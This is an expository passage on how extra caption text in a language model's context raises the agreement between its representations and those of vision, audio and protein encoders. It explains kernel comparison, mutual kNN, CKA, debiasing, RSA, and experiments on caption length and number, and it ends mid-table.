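# How text in the context moves a language model's representations toward those of image, audio and protein encoders

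## Comparing a language model with an encoder for another kind of data

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Other networks learn from photographs, sound recordings or proteins, without any text. Each of these models turns an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and researchers ask whether two models that share no training data organise the same items in the same way. They call the degree of agreement *alignment*. (The word is also used, in a separate sense, for AI systems acting in line with human values.) Early work treated the alignment between two trained models as fixed, but studies since 2025 have found that it also depends on the text that the language model receives along with each item.

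Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish of fried rice and omelette, to Qwen3, a family of language models trained only on text. They gave the matching image, from a collection of Wikipedia images, to DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images. Their version of DINOv2 represents an image with 768 numbers. The language models whose dimensions Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) examined in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* are wider, using between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers.

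One cannot subtract a vector of 768 numbers from a vector of 5,120. Cutting both to the same length would not help, because the twelfth number in one model has nothing to do with the twelfth in the other. Each model's axes are an accident of training. As Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, one could apply any invertible change of coordinates to the vectors at some point in a network, build the reverse change into the next step, and get exactly the same outputs.

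Relations between items are less accidental. Suppose that both models receive the same 1,024 things, one as images and the other as captions. For each model one computes the similarity of every item to every other and writes the results in a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. This table is the model's *kernel*. If f(x) is the vector that a model assigns to an item x, the entry for items i and j is the inner product

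K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ),

which for vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them. The table has the same shape whether the vectors had 768 entries or 5,120, and rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves it unchanged. What the comparison does need is *paired data*: a collection in which every image comes with a text about the same thing, so that row 17 stands for the same dish in both tables. The question about nasi goreng then has a definite form. Do the captions closest to it in the language model belong to the images closest to it in the vision model?

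A kernel still depends on some arbitrary choices of coordinates. Stretching one axis changes the angles between vectors, even though a later step in the network could undo a stretch as easily as a rotation. Comparing kernels therefore relies on the reasonable working assumption that distances inside a model are meaningful as they stand.

### From a text to a single vector

Before a language model processes a caption, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's *hidden state*. In models that write text from left to right, a hidden state depends on its token and all the text before it. The text supplied to the model is its *context*, and the *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The text half of CLIP, a model trained on images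 and their captions, has a context window of 77 tokens, so Herbst and colleagues had to split long captions into chunks and average their vectors.

Alignment can change because a token's hidden states depend on earlier text. A model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay the same between uses, but adding a sentence before the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" changes the hidden states of the caption's tokens. If the model continues the caption, the new tokens add hidden states to take into account.

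A caption of eight tokens gives eight vectors at each layer, but a kernel needs one vector per item. *Pooling* reduces many vectors to one, usually by taking their mean. This also works for proteins, which are chains of amino acids of very different lengths. *TACFormer* (2026), a system for drug design, uses the protein model ESM-2 to produce a vector of 1,280 numbers for each amino acid and averages these vectors, so a protein of any length is represented by 1,280 numbers. Many vision models instead use an extra token, the class token, whose vector summarizes the whole image.

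Researchers must also decide which layer to use. Some compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, while Wang and colleagues average over all layers. Scores from studies that made different choices are not directly comparable.

### The encoders and the datasets

An *encoder* here is a model that turns an image, a sound, a protein or some other object into a vector. Researchers keep it fixed as the reference. DINOv2 encodes images, and BEATs encodes sounds and was trained only on recordings of natural sounds. Both were trained without captions, which makes them better references than CLIP, which was trained with them. Agreement between a language model and CLIP could simply reflect the captions.

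ESM-3, the protein encoder, is a less pure case because it can take a protein's function as keywords, and so has had some contact with human descriptions. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), it handles a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and predicts whichever parts a user has masked. It comes in sizes from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. *PPI2Text* (2026) uses it as a fixed encoder. The sequence comes from a database, AlphaFold2 predicts the structure, and ESM-3 returns one vector per amino acid.

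The texts that go with the items differ a good deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Text that goes with them |
|---|---|---|
| WIT | Images from Wikipedia | Short and often noisy captions |
| DCI (Densely Captioned Images) | Images | Very detailed descriptions, which researchers also use in shortened form |
| DOCCI | Images | Long, fine-grained captions by human writers |
| AudioCaps | Sound clips from the AudioSet collection | One caption for each clip |
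| UniProt | Amino-acid sequences of proteins | Names and notes on what each protein does |

WIT captions are awkward because they can name a thing without describing how it looks. One caption, "Nasi goreng Pattaya", only names the dish. A DOCCI caption of the same plate would mention the omelette.

### Three meanings of convergence

Researchers use the word "convergence" for largely unrelated observations. One is that different models become more alike as they become more capable. The evidence comes from comparing many models, each with its own weights, and now covers more than images and text. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports agreement between small-molecule models trained on strings of characters and those trained on the positions of atoms. Protein models trained on sequences agreed with protein models trained on structures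 almost twice as strongly as the best of these small-molecule pairs did.

Researchers can also compare a single network with itself as its weights change during training. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), cites one finding that a network's lower layers settle early while its higher layers keep changing, and another that representational similarity passes through distinct phases during training.

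In context-induced alignment, only the text in the language model's context changes, while the weights of both the model and the encoder stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues let Qwen3 continue the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without further instruction, it wrote about where the dish comes from and where people eat it. They averaged the hidden states over this continuation to represent the caption, and its nearest neighbours included a Thai dish, a species of skink from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When they told the model to imagine seeing what the caption describes, it wrote about rice, omelette, sauce and toppings. The neighbours then included filled pancakes with blackberries and spaghetti with pulled pork, and more of them matched the neighbours that DINOv2 found for the image. Wang and colleagues picked this example from those with the largest gain, so it illustrates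 the effect but not its usual size.

These observations support different inferences. If larger language models agree better with vision encoders, that tells us about what training produces. When adding text to the context increases the agreement of a single model, the increase cannot come from further training, because the weights are fixed. Either the added text supplies the information itself, or it leads the model to use something its weights already held, and separate experiments are needed to tell which.

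### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The question comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only by the shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the structure of those events.

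They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so a model that must do more tasks has fewer suitable representations. A larger model is more likely to come close to the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further limits the representations they are likely to learn.

They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world, and the proof makes plain what the hypothesis needs. Imagine a learner that receives pairs of observations and must tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the inner product of the vectors it assigns to observations a and b comes to equal, up to a constant,

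log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and that one could recover the event from either. The images then occur together with the same probabilities as the corresponding sentences. A learner that has only images and a learner that has only sentences must end with the same kernel.

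Real captions do not satisfy the supposition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. For example, a description cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, nor can a photograph convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggested a weaker claim, that the information shared by the two inputs limits how far agreement can rise. In a preliminary test on DCI, they found that denser captions brought the two kinds of model into closer agreement. This part of the paper matters most for context-induced alignment because one can change a caption without changing either model.

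The main experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" held the captions fixed and varied the models. It used 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and vision models trained in several ways. At each layer, it represented a caption by the average of its hidden states and an image by its class token. The score for a pair of layers was the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common, and the highest score across all pairs was kept. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear.

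The agreement was modest. The best score was 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two models shared between one and two of an item's ten neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Back into Plato's Cave* that chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences. They also tried putting the caption inside a sentence announcing an image and reading the hidden state of the last token. This gave similar trends and slightly lower scores than averaging, while the last token without such a sentence gave no strong signal.

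Researchers have since re-examined the experiment. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off in recent models and that the agreement is coarse. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that agreement scores need to be calibrated against a baseline of no agreement. Herbst and colleagues found the trend again in newer models when the captions were clean and informative.

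### Mapping one space onto another

In an earlier study, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) reached a related result without comparing kernels. They tried to align the vectors of fourteen vision models with those of fourteen language models. For each concept, such as a kind of tool or tree, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many images and a language model's vectors for the word over sentences from Wikipedia. Where the two spaces had different dimensions, they compressed the larger one to the size of the smaller. Then they looked for the rotation, with reflections allowed, that brought the image vectors as close as possible to the word vectors. Such a map cannot stretch or bend a set of points, so it succeeds only if the two sets already have much the same shape.

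The map was fitted on 70% of the concepts and tested on the rest. A test concept counted as a success if the right word was among the 100 nearest to the mapped image vector, out of 79,059 candidates. The best pair of models, ResNet152 for images and OPT-30B for text, succeeded for 64.1% of concepts, compared with 0.15% for random retrieval. A control that represented each word only by its length and frequency reached 0.61%, so the tendency of common words to name commonly photographed things does not explain the result. The success rate rose with the size of the language model.

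A neighbourhood of 100 words is broad. Li and colleagues describe it as roughly a coarse class of meaning, and the map found the exact word only about one time in twenty. ResNet152 was also trained on images that people had sorted into categories, which may have pulled its space towards language. The vision models trained without labels are therefore better evidence, and they scored lower. All the methods they tried for aligning the two spaces without known pairs failed, although 297 pairs were enough to do far better than chance.

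The map was least accurate for words with several meanings. With the same two models, it placed 57.2% of names with a single meaning correctly but only 25.4% of those with four or more. Averaging over sentences probably explains much of this gap, because it gives a word like "crane" one vector somewhere between the bird and the machine, even though the surrounding text in any particular sentence would have distinguished the two.

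## How similarity between two representations is scored

Li and colleagues had to fit a map between two spaces before measuring how well they matched. Comparing kernels requires no such map, but researchers still have to choose a measure of agreement. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (*mutual kNN*) counts shared neighbours, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the kernels' entries, and *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares the order of all the distances. A pair of models can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

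### Mutual kNN

For each item, one finds the k items most similar to it in the language model and the k items most similar to it in the encoder. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ R(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, S(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the language model, R(i) is the corresponding set in the encoder, and the vertical bars give the number of items in both sets. An item never counts as its own neighbour. Nearness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is 1 if the two sets match for every item and 0 if they never share a neighbour.

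The following invented example has six items and k = 2, and it borrows its theme from the nasi goreng caption.

| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fried rice in an omelette | B, C | D, F | 0 |
| B, pancakes | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C, spaghetti | A, B | A, B | 2 |
| D, a Thai temple | E, F | A, E | 1 |
| E, a Korean cultural centre | D, F | A, D | 1 |
| F, a skink | D, E | A, D | 1 |

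The vision model places the three dishes close together. The language model receives only the name of dish A, which suggests a region more than an appearance, so the temple and the skink are closest to A. The two models' neighbour lists share 7 of 12 entries, which gives a score of 7/12, or 0.58. One item can be a neighbour of another without the reverse being true. Dish A is one of the two captions nearest to the pancakes, but the pancakes are not among the two nearest to A.

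Now suppose a visual description replaces A's caption and brings A closer to B and C than to anything else, while A's other distances stay the same. A's list becomes {B, C}, which matches the image list, and the score rises to 9/12, or 0.75. The score stays below 1 because A is still on the lists of the temple, the cultural centre and the skink, whose distances to A have not changed. In a real experiment all the texts change at once, so many lists change.

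Mutual kNN can be confused with "mutual nearest neighbours", which the survey by Lu and colleagues defines as two items from different sets, each of which is among the other's nearest. Finding them requires distances between one model's vectors and the other's, which mutual kNN never uses. Huh and colleagues at one point describe mutual kNN as "intersection over union", but their formula divides by k. The two calculations give different results whenever lists match only in part. Two lists of two items that share one item have three items in their union, so under intersection over union they would count for 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the first score in the example would be 0.50.

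Mutual kNN depends only on which items are neighbours. With k = 10, moving an item from first to tenth place on a list doesn't affect the score, but moving it from tenth to eleventh can. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved under mild conditions that the expected loss of overlap depends on how many items cross this boundary, and not on changes far beyond it.

### The score that chance would give

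Two unrelated models still share some neighbours by chance. If the encoder ordered the other n − 1 items at random, each neighbour on the language model's list would also be on the encoder's list with probability k/(n − 1), which is therefore the expected score. In the six-item example, with k = 2, it is 2/5, or 0.4. For 1,024 items and k = 10, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Koepke and colleagues use k/n, which is almost the same for large collections. Huh and colleagues' best pair scored 0.16, which is far above chance for 1,024 items but would be below chance in the six-item example.

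The formula (s − c)/(1 − c) corrects a score s for a chance level c, so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. The two scores in the example become 0.31 and 0.58. Koepke and colleagues point out that with 1,024 items, the correction changes a score by at most about 0.009.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. It uses every entry of the two kernels. Let K be the language model's kernel and L the encoder's. The first step is to *centre* each table:

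K̄(i, j) = K(i, j) − r(i) − r(j) + m

Here r(i) is the average of row i and m is the average of the whole table. This has the same effect as moving the origin to the average of all the vectors. Without this step, a large component that all of a model's vectors had in common would make every entry large, and two tables of this kind would look alike whatever the items were. The score is then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄(i, j) L̄(i, j) / √( Σᵢⱼ K̄(i, j)² · Σᵢⱼ L̄(i, j)² )

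where each sum runs over all pairs of items i and j. If one reads each centred table as a single long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from 0 to 1. Papers often write the centred table as HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries all equal 1/n. They call the numerator, divided by (n − 1)², the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. The division cancels in CKA.

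CKA depends mostly on the directions in which each model's vectors vary most. A centred kernel breaks down into separate directions of variation, each with a strength, and CKA weights the match between two directions by the product of their strengths. Suppose that each model has one direction of strength 10 and one of strength 1. If the models share only the strong direction, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. If they share only the weak one, it is 1/101, or 0.01. Two models could therefore score highly because both separate food, buildings and animals, even if their arrangements of items within those groups have nothing in common.

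Kornblith and colleagues regard this weighting as an advantage. They observed that networks trained from different random starting points have similar strong directions, which suggests that the strength of a direction carries information. The alternative is a score that stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, including one that stretches weak directions to match strong ones. They proved that when vectors have at least as many entries as there are items, such a score generally comes out the same for every representation, because a linear map can then turn any arrangement of the items into any other. This applies to a language model with 5,120 numbers per vector and 1,024 captions.

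### Why CKA needs debiasing

The ordinary form of CKA gives high scores to unrelated data when vectors are long and items are few. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for tables of random numbers. If one model's vectors have p entries and the other's have q, the expected score is about

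√( p / (p + n + 1) ) · √( q / (q + n + 1) )

For 1,024 items, random representations with 768 entries for the vision model and 1,536 for the language model would score 0.51. With 5,120 entries for the language model, the score would be 0.60. A wider language model would thus appear to agree better with the vision model even if both produced noise. Real representations concentrate their variation in fewer directions than random numbers do, so the inflation should be smaller in practice, but it still favours wider models.

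The cause lies on the diagonal of the kernel, which holds each item's similarity to itself. Unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries shrink towards zero, and both tables come to look like the same diagonal stripe. *Debiased* CKA sets the diagonal to zero and centres the remaining entries with slightly different divisors:

Kᵁ(i, j) = K(i, j) − s(i)/(n − 2) − s(j)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)) for i ≠ j

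Here s(i) is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table, both without the diagonal, and Kᵁ(i, i) stays at zero. The rest of the formula is the same, with Kᵁ and Lᵁ in place of K̄ and L̄. With these divisors, the numerator averages zero for unrelated data, and the score can now range from −1 to 1.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture, ordinary CKA barely fell, but debiased CKA dropped to zero. For magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was the same with or without shuffling, and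 debiased CKA showed no agreement even in the correct order. A high CKA value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form was used.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals, species, and brains with neural networks. For each model one lists the distances between all pairs of items, which for n items gives N = n(n − 1)/2 distances. One then ranks each list from the shortest distance to the longest and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties,

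RSA = 1 − 6 Σₚ (aₚ − bₚ)² / ( N(N² − 1) )

where p runs over the pairs of items, aₚ is the rank of pair p in the language model and bₚ is its rank in the encoder. The score is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Some researchers correlate the distances themselves instead of their ranks.

The six items have fifteen pairs. These invented ranks fit the neighbour lists given earlier:

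| Pair | Images | Captions | Captions, with a visual description of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B–C | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| D–E | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D–F | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| E–F | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| A–D | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| A–E | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| A–F | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| B–D, B–E, B–F, C–D, C–E, C–F | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 |

The squared differences between the image ranks and the original caption ranks add up to 192, which gives an RSA score of 0.66. With the visual description they add up to 84, and the score rises to 0.85. Mutual kNN also rises. If the language model's ranking of the six pairs in the last row were reversed, RSA would fall to 0.725, but mutual kNN would stay at 0.75 because none of these pairs are neighbours in either model.

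In a large collection, most pairs of items are far apart. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of its pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) weights every pair equally, so a model can get a good score by ordering distant pairs well, even if it orders close ones badly.

### Changes that leave the scores unaltered

A useful score should not depend on a model's arbitrary axes. The table shows how changing only one model's vectors affects each score. It assumes cosine similarity for mutual kNN and Euclidean distance for RSA.

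| Change | Mutual kNN | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating all the vectors together | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all the vectors by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding the same vector to each | Can change | Same | Same |
| Stretching distances unevenly but keeping their order | Same | Can change | Same |
| Stretching one axis | Can change | Can change | Can change |

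Rotating all the vectors in a representation doesn't change its CKA score, because a rotation preserves every length and angle. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score either, because every distance changes in the same proportion and the denominator of CKA cancels the change.

Murphy and colleagues describe RSA as sensitive to rotation, which seems to contradict the first row. Whether it is sensitive depends on the distance measure. A common version of RSA uses the correlation between the entries of two vectors, which involves subtracting the average of each vector's entries from that vector. That average depends on the choice of axes, so rotation can change the correlation. Rotation does not change straight-line distance or cosine.

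As part of a more general scheme, Shi and colleagues rank the scores by how strictly they define perfect agreement. If two models agree on all distances up to a common scale, every score is perfect. If they agree only on the order of the distances, RSA and mutual kNN are perfect but CKA may not be. If they agree only on the neighbour lists, only mutual kNN is guaranteed to be perfect. This ranking does not hold for partial agreement, where one score can rise while another falls.

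### Why scores from different studies do not compare

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, scored one set of vectors from Qwen3 and DINOv2 in two ways. Debiased CKA was 0.41, and mutual kNN with k = 10 was 0.15. Neither number is more correct, because CKA is a cosine between two tables and mutual kNN is a share of neighbours. A score of 0.41 in one study shows stronger agreement than 0.15 in another only if both studies used the same score.

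The score also depends on k. As k approaches the number of items, both lists come to include everything, so mutual kNN approaches 1 for any two models. For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model on 1,024 pairs from WIT, Koepke and colleagues obtained 0.135 with k = 10 and 0.058 with k = 1. The k = 10 score is higher, but it is about 14 times its chance level, compared with about 59 times for k = 1.

The *gallery* is the set of items searched for neighbours. Adding items to it can change the score without changing any existing vector. If a plain omelette were added to the example as a seventh item, it might take a place on A's image list, its caption list, or both. Koepke and colleagues found that the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they used a gallery of 15 million images and captions. This drop is also relevant to how fine-grained the shared structure is.

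Whether a trend appears can depend on the score. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. To study the difference, they built a score that applies the CKA formula only to pairs that are close in both models. The trend became clearer as they narrowed this score from the whole gallery to small neighbourhoods. Their reason is sensible, but they chose the neighbour score after seeing little with CKA, so their result is stronger evidence that models agree about close neighbours than that they agree in general.

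In 2026, Wang and colleagues instead used debiased CKA as their main score, because mutual kNN is noisy in small collections and depends on k. They also checked that their main patterns appeared with mutual kNN, which is more informative than using either score alone.

### Choices made before scoring

Researchers also decide how to extract the vectors, and these decisions can change a score as much as the formula does.

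The first choices are how to pool over positions and which layers to use. In 2026, Wang and colleagues averaged over positions in both the encoder and the language model, instead of using a class token, and took the final layer of each. In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, the average over all layers often scored higher than any single layer, but in the 2026 study it only did about as well as the best layer. In the 2026 study, vectors from a prompt also agreed best with the encoder at intermediate layers, while vectors from text that the model wrote itself did not, so comparing the two at the final layer puts the prompt at a disadvantage.

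*Normalisation* scales every vector to length one, so that only its direction counts. *Clipping* limits extreme entries, which matters because language models often have a few coordinates with very large values. Suppose a vector has 768 entries, one of which is 100 for every item, while the others vary around zero with a typical size of 1. The large entry contributes 10,000 to the inner product of any two vectors, so their cosine is about 0.93 whatever the items are. Huh and colleagues therefore clip values above the 95th percentile. Wang and colleagues clip before they normalise, while Koepke and colleagues normalise first.

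Reporting the best pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, tends to raise the score. A language model with 32 layers and an encoder with 12 give 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 scores is partly due to chance. The chance level k/(n − 1) applies to a single pair of layers chosen beforehand, so it is too low for the best of many. Shuffling the items and repeating the whole search gives a fairer baseline. When the same model is given short and long captions, the best layer may also differ between them, and the difference in score then reflects the change of layer as well as the change of text.

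## What happens when the context holds a fuller description

Researchers can change a language model's input by giving it more text about each item. In the experiments described here, people or another model wrote this text beforehand, and the language model under study only processed it.

### Shortening a long description

Huh and colleagues ran the first test of this kind, a preliminary one on DCI. They had the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct summarise each description to a set number of words. They prompted it to keep as much salient visual information as possible, especially from the start of the description. The average alignment across all their vision and language models rose as the summaries grew longer.

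The researchers suggested that a denser caption comes closer to picking out a single image. A long description fits very few of the thousands of photographs that match "a dish on a table." But the longer summaries had both more words and more information, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

Herbst and colleagues used a similar design with newer models and the human-written descriptions in DOCCI. They had Qwen3-8B shorten each description to about 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of its length, and told it to drop details rather than condense them. One original describes a black teddy bear in 177 words. The shortest version, at 35 words, keeps the bear, its hat and bow, the dresser behind it and the toys nearby, but loses the tan paws, the grey wall and the shadows. It is about a fifth of the original length, so "10%" is only a rough label.

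Alignment fell as the captions became shorter, but the ranking of the model pairs hardly changed. At every caption length, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2, two language models specialised for producing one vector per text, aligned better with DINOv2 and DINOv3 than CLIP's text encoder did with its own image encoder. Splitting long captions into chunks may have put CLIP at a disadvantage, but this cannot explain the result for captions short enough to fit in its context window.

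### Adding captions by different people

In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) combined several descriptions of the same video. They used 1,024 clips from VATEX, a collection of YouTube videos of about ten seconds each. Every clip had ten English captions, each written by a different person and usually a sentence of around 15 words. They joined between one and ten of a clip's captions into a single string, gave it to the language model Gemma 2 9B, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens. They measured alignment with mutual kNN, using k = 10 and the best pair of layers. Going from one caption to ten raised alignment by about 60% on average.

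They also fitted a formula to the scores:

score = S − A/Fᵃ − B/Nᵇ

Here F is the number of video frames the encoder receives, N is the number of captions, and S is the score the pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions. A, a, B and b are constants fitted to each pair. For DINOv2, the fitted values are S = 0.37, A = 0.05, a = 1.76, B = 0.13 and b = 1.4. With one frame, the formula gives 0.19 for one caption, 0.27 for two and 0.31 for ten, so the second caption adds more than the next eight together. The score for one frame can never exceed 0.32, however many captions are used.

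For VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained on video without text, B was again 0.13, so extra captions helped both encoders about equally. Extra frames helped VideoMAEv2 more, but they change the encoder's input, not the language model's context. The formula accounts for at least 98% of the variation in the scores for both encoders (R² ≥ 0.98), but its limits are extrapolated from at most ten captions.

Ten people describing a clip notice different things, but they also repeat its main subject in different words. Zhu and colleagues emphasise this variety. For another dataset, which had one long caption per video, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each caption into ten short ones. The short captions could give higher alignment than the original. Splitting a caption should add little or no information about the video, so the wording and arrangement of the text probably matter too.

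### One context or an average of vectors

There are two ways to combine several captions, and only one of them tests the effect of context. Let f(t) be the vector that a language model produces for a text t. One can join the captions t₁ to tₘ and compute

f(t₁ t₂ … tₘ),

as Zhu and colleagues did. Each caption's hidden states then depend on the captions before it. Alternatively, one can give the model each caption separately and average the results:

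( f(t₁) + f(t₂) + … + f(tₘ) ) / m.

Here no caption affects the hidden states of another. If alignment rises, the cause is the averaging and not a fuller context.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, averaged separate vectors. They compared DINOv2 with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA models on 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, which has five human captions per image. To measure *linear predictivity*, they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's and calculated how well its predictions correlated with the actual values for items left out of the fitting. The score depends on which model's vectors are used to predict the other's.

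Alignment rose with every caption added to the average. A further test, meant to find where the gain ended, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase the human captions until each image had 15. The score for predicting language vectors from image vectors rose until about ten captions and then levelled off. Averaging brought no benefit when the captions were shuffled among the images, so the captions had to describe the right image.

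A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose each caption's vector is the sum of a part shared by all captions of the image and an error due to its wording. If the errors are independent, averaging m captions divides their variance by m. Ten captions remove 90% of it, and five more remove only another three percentage points. The model also fits the finding that averaging captions helped mainly when the language vectors were being predicted, since the wording an annotator happened to choose can't be predicted from the image. Errors in paraphrases of the same sentence are unlikely to be fully independent, so the model is only approximate.

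Averaging could also explain part of the 60% gain in the video experiment. Zhu and colleagues changed the context, but they also averaged over the tokens of ten captions instead of one, which should reduce the influence of any one person's wording. Comparing the score of f(t₁ … tₘ) with the score of the average of the separate vectors, using the same captions and models, would show how much the context itself contributes. The language models in the DCI and DOCCI experiments also received each description as a single context, and the longer descriptions gave more tokens to average.

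### Where the gain stops

Koepke and colleagues tested much longer texts. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and had a Gemini 3 model write seven descriptions of each. The shortest was a sentence of fewer than 15 words, and the longest was meant to have at least 1,000 words. Because Gemini worked from the image itself, the longer texts could include details that no human caption had mentioned. They compared DINOv2 with twelve language models using RSA and CKA, and corrected each score for chance by shuffling the captions and repeating the search for the best layers.

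Agreement rose as the descriptions got longer and levelled off between 100 and 250 words. It levelled off at about 100 words when the comparison covered only how the models arranged images within a single category. On the 1,024 images from WIT, it levelled off at about 250 words, after RSA had risen from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82.

The other experiments are consistent with this range. Ten VATEX captions total about 150 words, and the fitted curve is almost flat at that length. The teddy bear's description has 177 words. If that length is typical of DOCCI captions, they end roughly where the plateau begins, which may be why Herbst and colleagues saw alignment fall as soon as they began shortening the captions.

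Koepke and colleagues argue that missing detail cannot limit agreement beyond this point, because more detail no longer helps and two vision models still agree with each other much better than vision and language models do. Long texts also don't seem to distort each language model's representations differently, since language models agreed closely with one another on the WIT images whatever the length of Gemini's description (RSA between 0.92 and 0.99). Pooling could still be the cause. In a 1,000-word description, much of the average comes from textures, lighting and background, which could dilute the main subject in every language model alike. The language models would then still agree with one another, but their agreement with DINOv2 would not improve.

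### Whether more capable language models agree better with vision

The captions also matter for the original evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had found that better language models agreed more with vision models on WIT. Koepke and colleagues checked whether this continued in newer models, using 55 language models and the original WIT captions. Nineteen of these came from the earlier study and 36 were more recent. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line that predicted alignment from benchmark performance in the 19 older models, and then applied the line to the recent ones. They measured its success by

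R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where a is a recent model's alignment, â is the prediction and ā is the average for the recent models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the line does no better than ā. A negative value means that it does worse.

| Benchmark | Older models, mutual kNN | Recent models, mutual kNN | Recent models, RSA | Recent models, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
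| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |

With mutual kNN, the trend partly continued for the two benchmarks closest to ordinary text prediction but failed for the four that test knowledge and reasoning. Recent models that beat the strongest older model on those four did not agree better with DINOv2. The trend still failed when Koepke and colleagues left out models trained further after text prediction, for example to follow instructions. However, some of the original lines were already poor predictors. The line for GSM8K accounted for only a third of the variation among the older models,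 so its failure on new ones is not very surprising.

Herbst and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by changing the captions. They measured how well 21 language models aligned with DINOv3 at the best pair of layers, then computed the correlation r between the models' alignment and their accuracy on MMLU. A low p means that a correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance.

| Captions | r | p |
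|---|---|---|
| WIT, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DOCCI, original | 0.66 | 0.001 |
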